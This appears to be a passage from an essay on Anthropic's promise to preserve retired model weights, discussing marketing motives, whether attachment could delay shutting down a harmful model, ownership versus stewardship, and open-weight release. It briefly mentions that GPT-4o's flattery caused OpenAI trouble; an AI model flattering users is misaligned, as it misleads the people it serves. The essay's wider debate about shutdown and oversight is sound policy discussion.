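TuttoTech's *Ecco cosa fa Anthropic con la sua “vecchia” intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported that some critics regarded the blog as clever marketing. By early March the blog had more than 2,000 subscribers, and most comments on the first essay were friendly. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for continued access partly because so many people liked it. If the main aim were to protect models' interests, an unpopular model would have just as good a claim to continued access.

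The best reply is that a company has to begin somewhere, and can reasonably begin with a model whose users will also benefit. A promise can be worth making even if it is also good publicity. The stronger test will come when Anthropic retires a model that is expensive to keep and has few admirers, because its promise about weights applies to that model too.

A more serious worry is that people who care about a model will hesitate to stop it when it does harm. Staff who have interviewed a model and published its essays might look for reasons to wait, and users might campaign to keep it. The GPT-4o protests partly support this worry, because OpenAI restored a model whose flattery had already caused the company trouble. But OpenAI was responding to paying customers and had not declared an emergency. None of this evidence shows a company delaying an urgent shutdown out of concern for a model.

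Preserving the weights may make it easier to stop a model, because whoever gives the order knows it can be reversed. Anthropic's promise restricts deletion, not withdrawal from public service, so the company can still withdraw any model at any time. As published, the promise has no exception for a released model that proves dangerous, so Anthropic would have to guard that model's weights against theft for as long as the company exists. Such an exception would weaken the promise only slightly and would answer most of this objection.

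### An owner's promise

Anthropic is, strictly speaking, the owner of Claude Opus 3 rather than its steward. It built the model, holds the weights, and decides who may use the model and which essays appear. Its published commitments name no one who could enforce them, and it could easily change them.

Anthropic's defenders could answer that ownership makes the care possible, since only the owner has the weights and can pay for the computers, and that breaking such a public promise would damage the company's reputation. Both points are fair, and they describe a responsible owner. But the promise lasts only as long as the company, and reputation is least likely to protect the weights when the company is failing. If the company fails, creditors could claim the weights as an asset, and a buyer might have no obligation to keep them. Honoré listed exposure to such claims as an ordinary part of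 ownership.

A stricter form of stewardship would need someone outside Anthropic with a duty to preserve the model. Anthropic could deposit a copy with an independent archive that had money to store it, no right to profit from it, and instructions for what to do if the company closed. The archive would need strong security, and the contract would have to specify who could order the deletion of a dangerous model.

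Some GPT-4o users wanted OpenAI to publish the weights instead. Anyone with suitable computers could then have kept the model running, and no company could have taken it away. But OpenAI also could not have withdrawn the model if it had turned out to be seriously harmful, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not close their pools.
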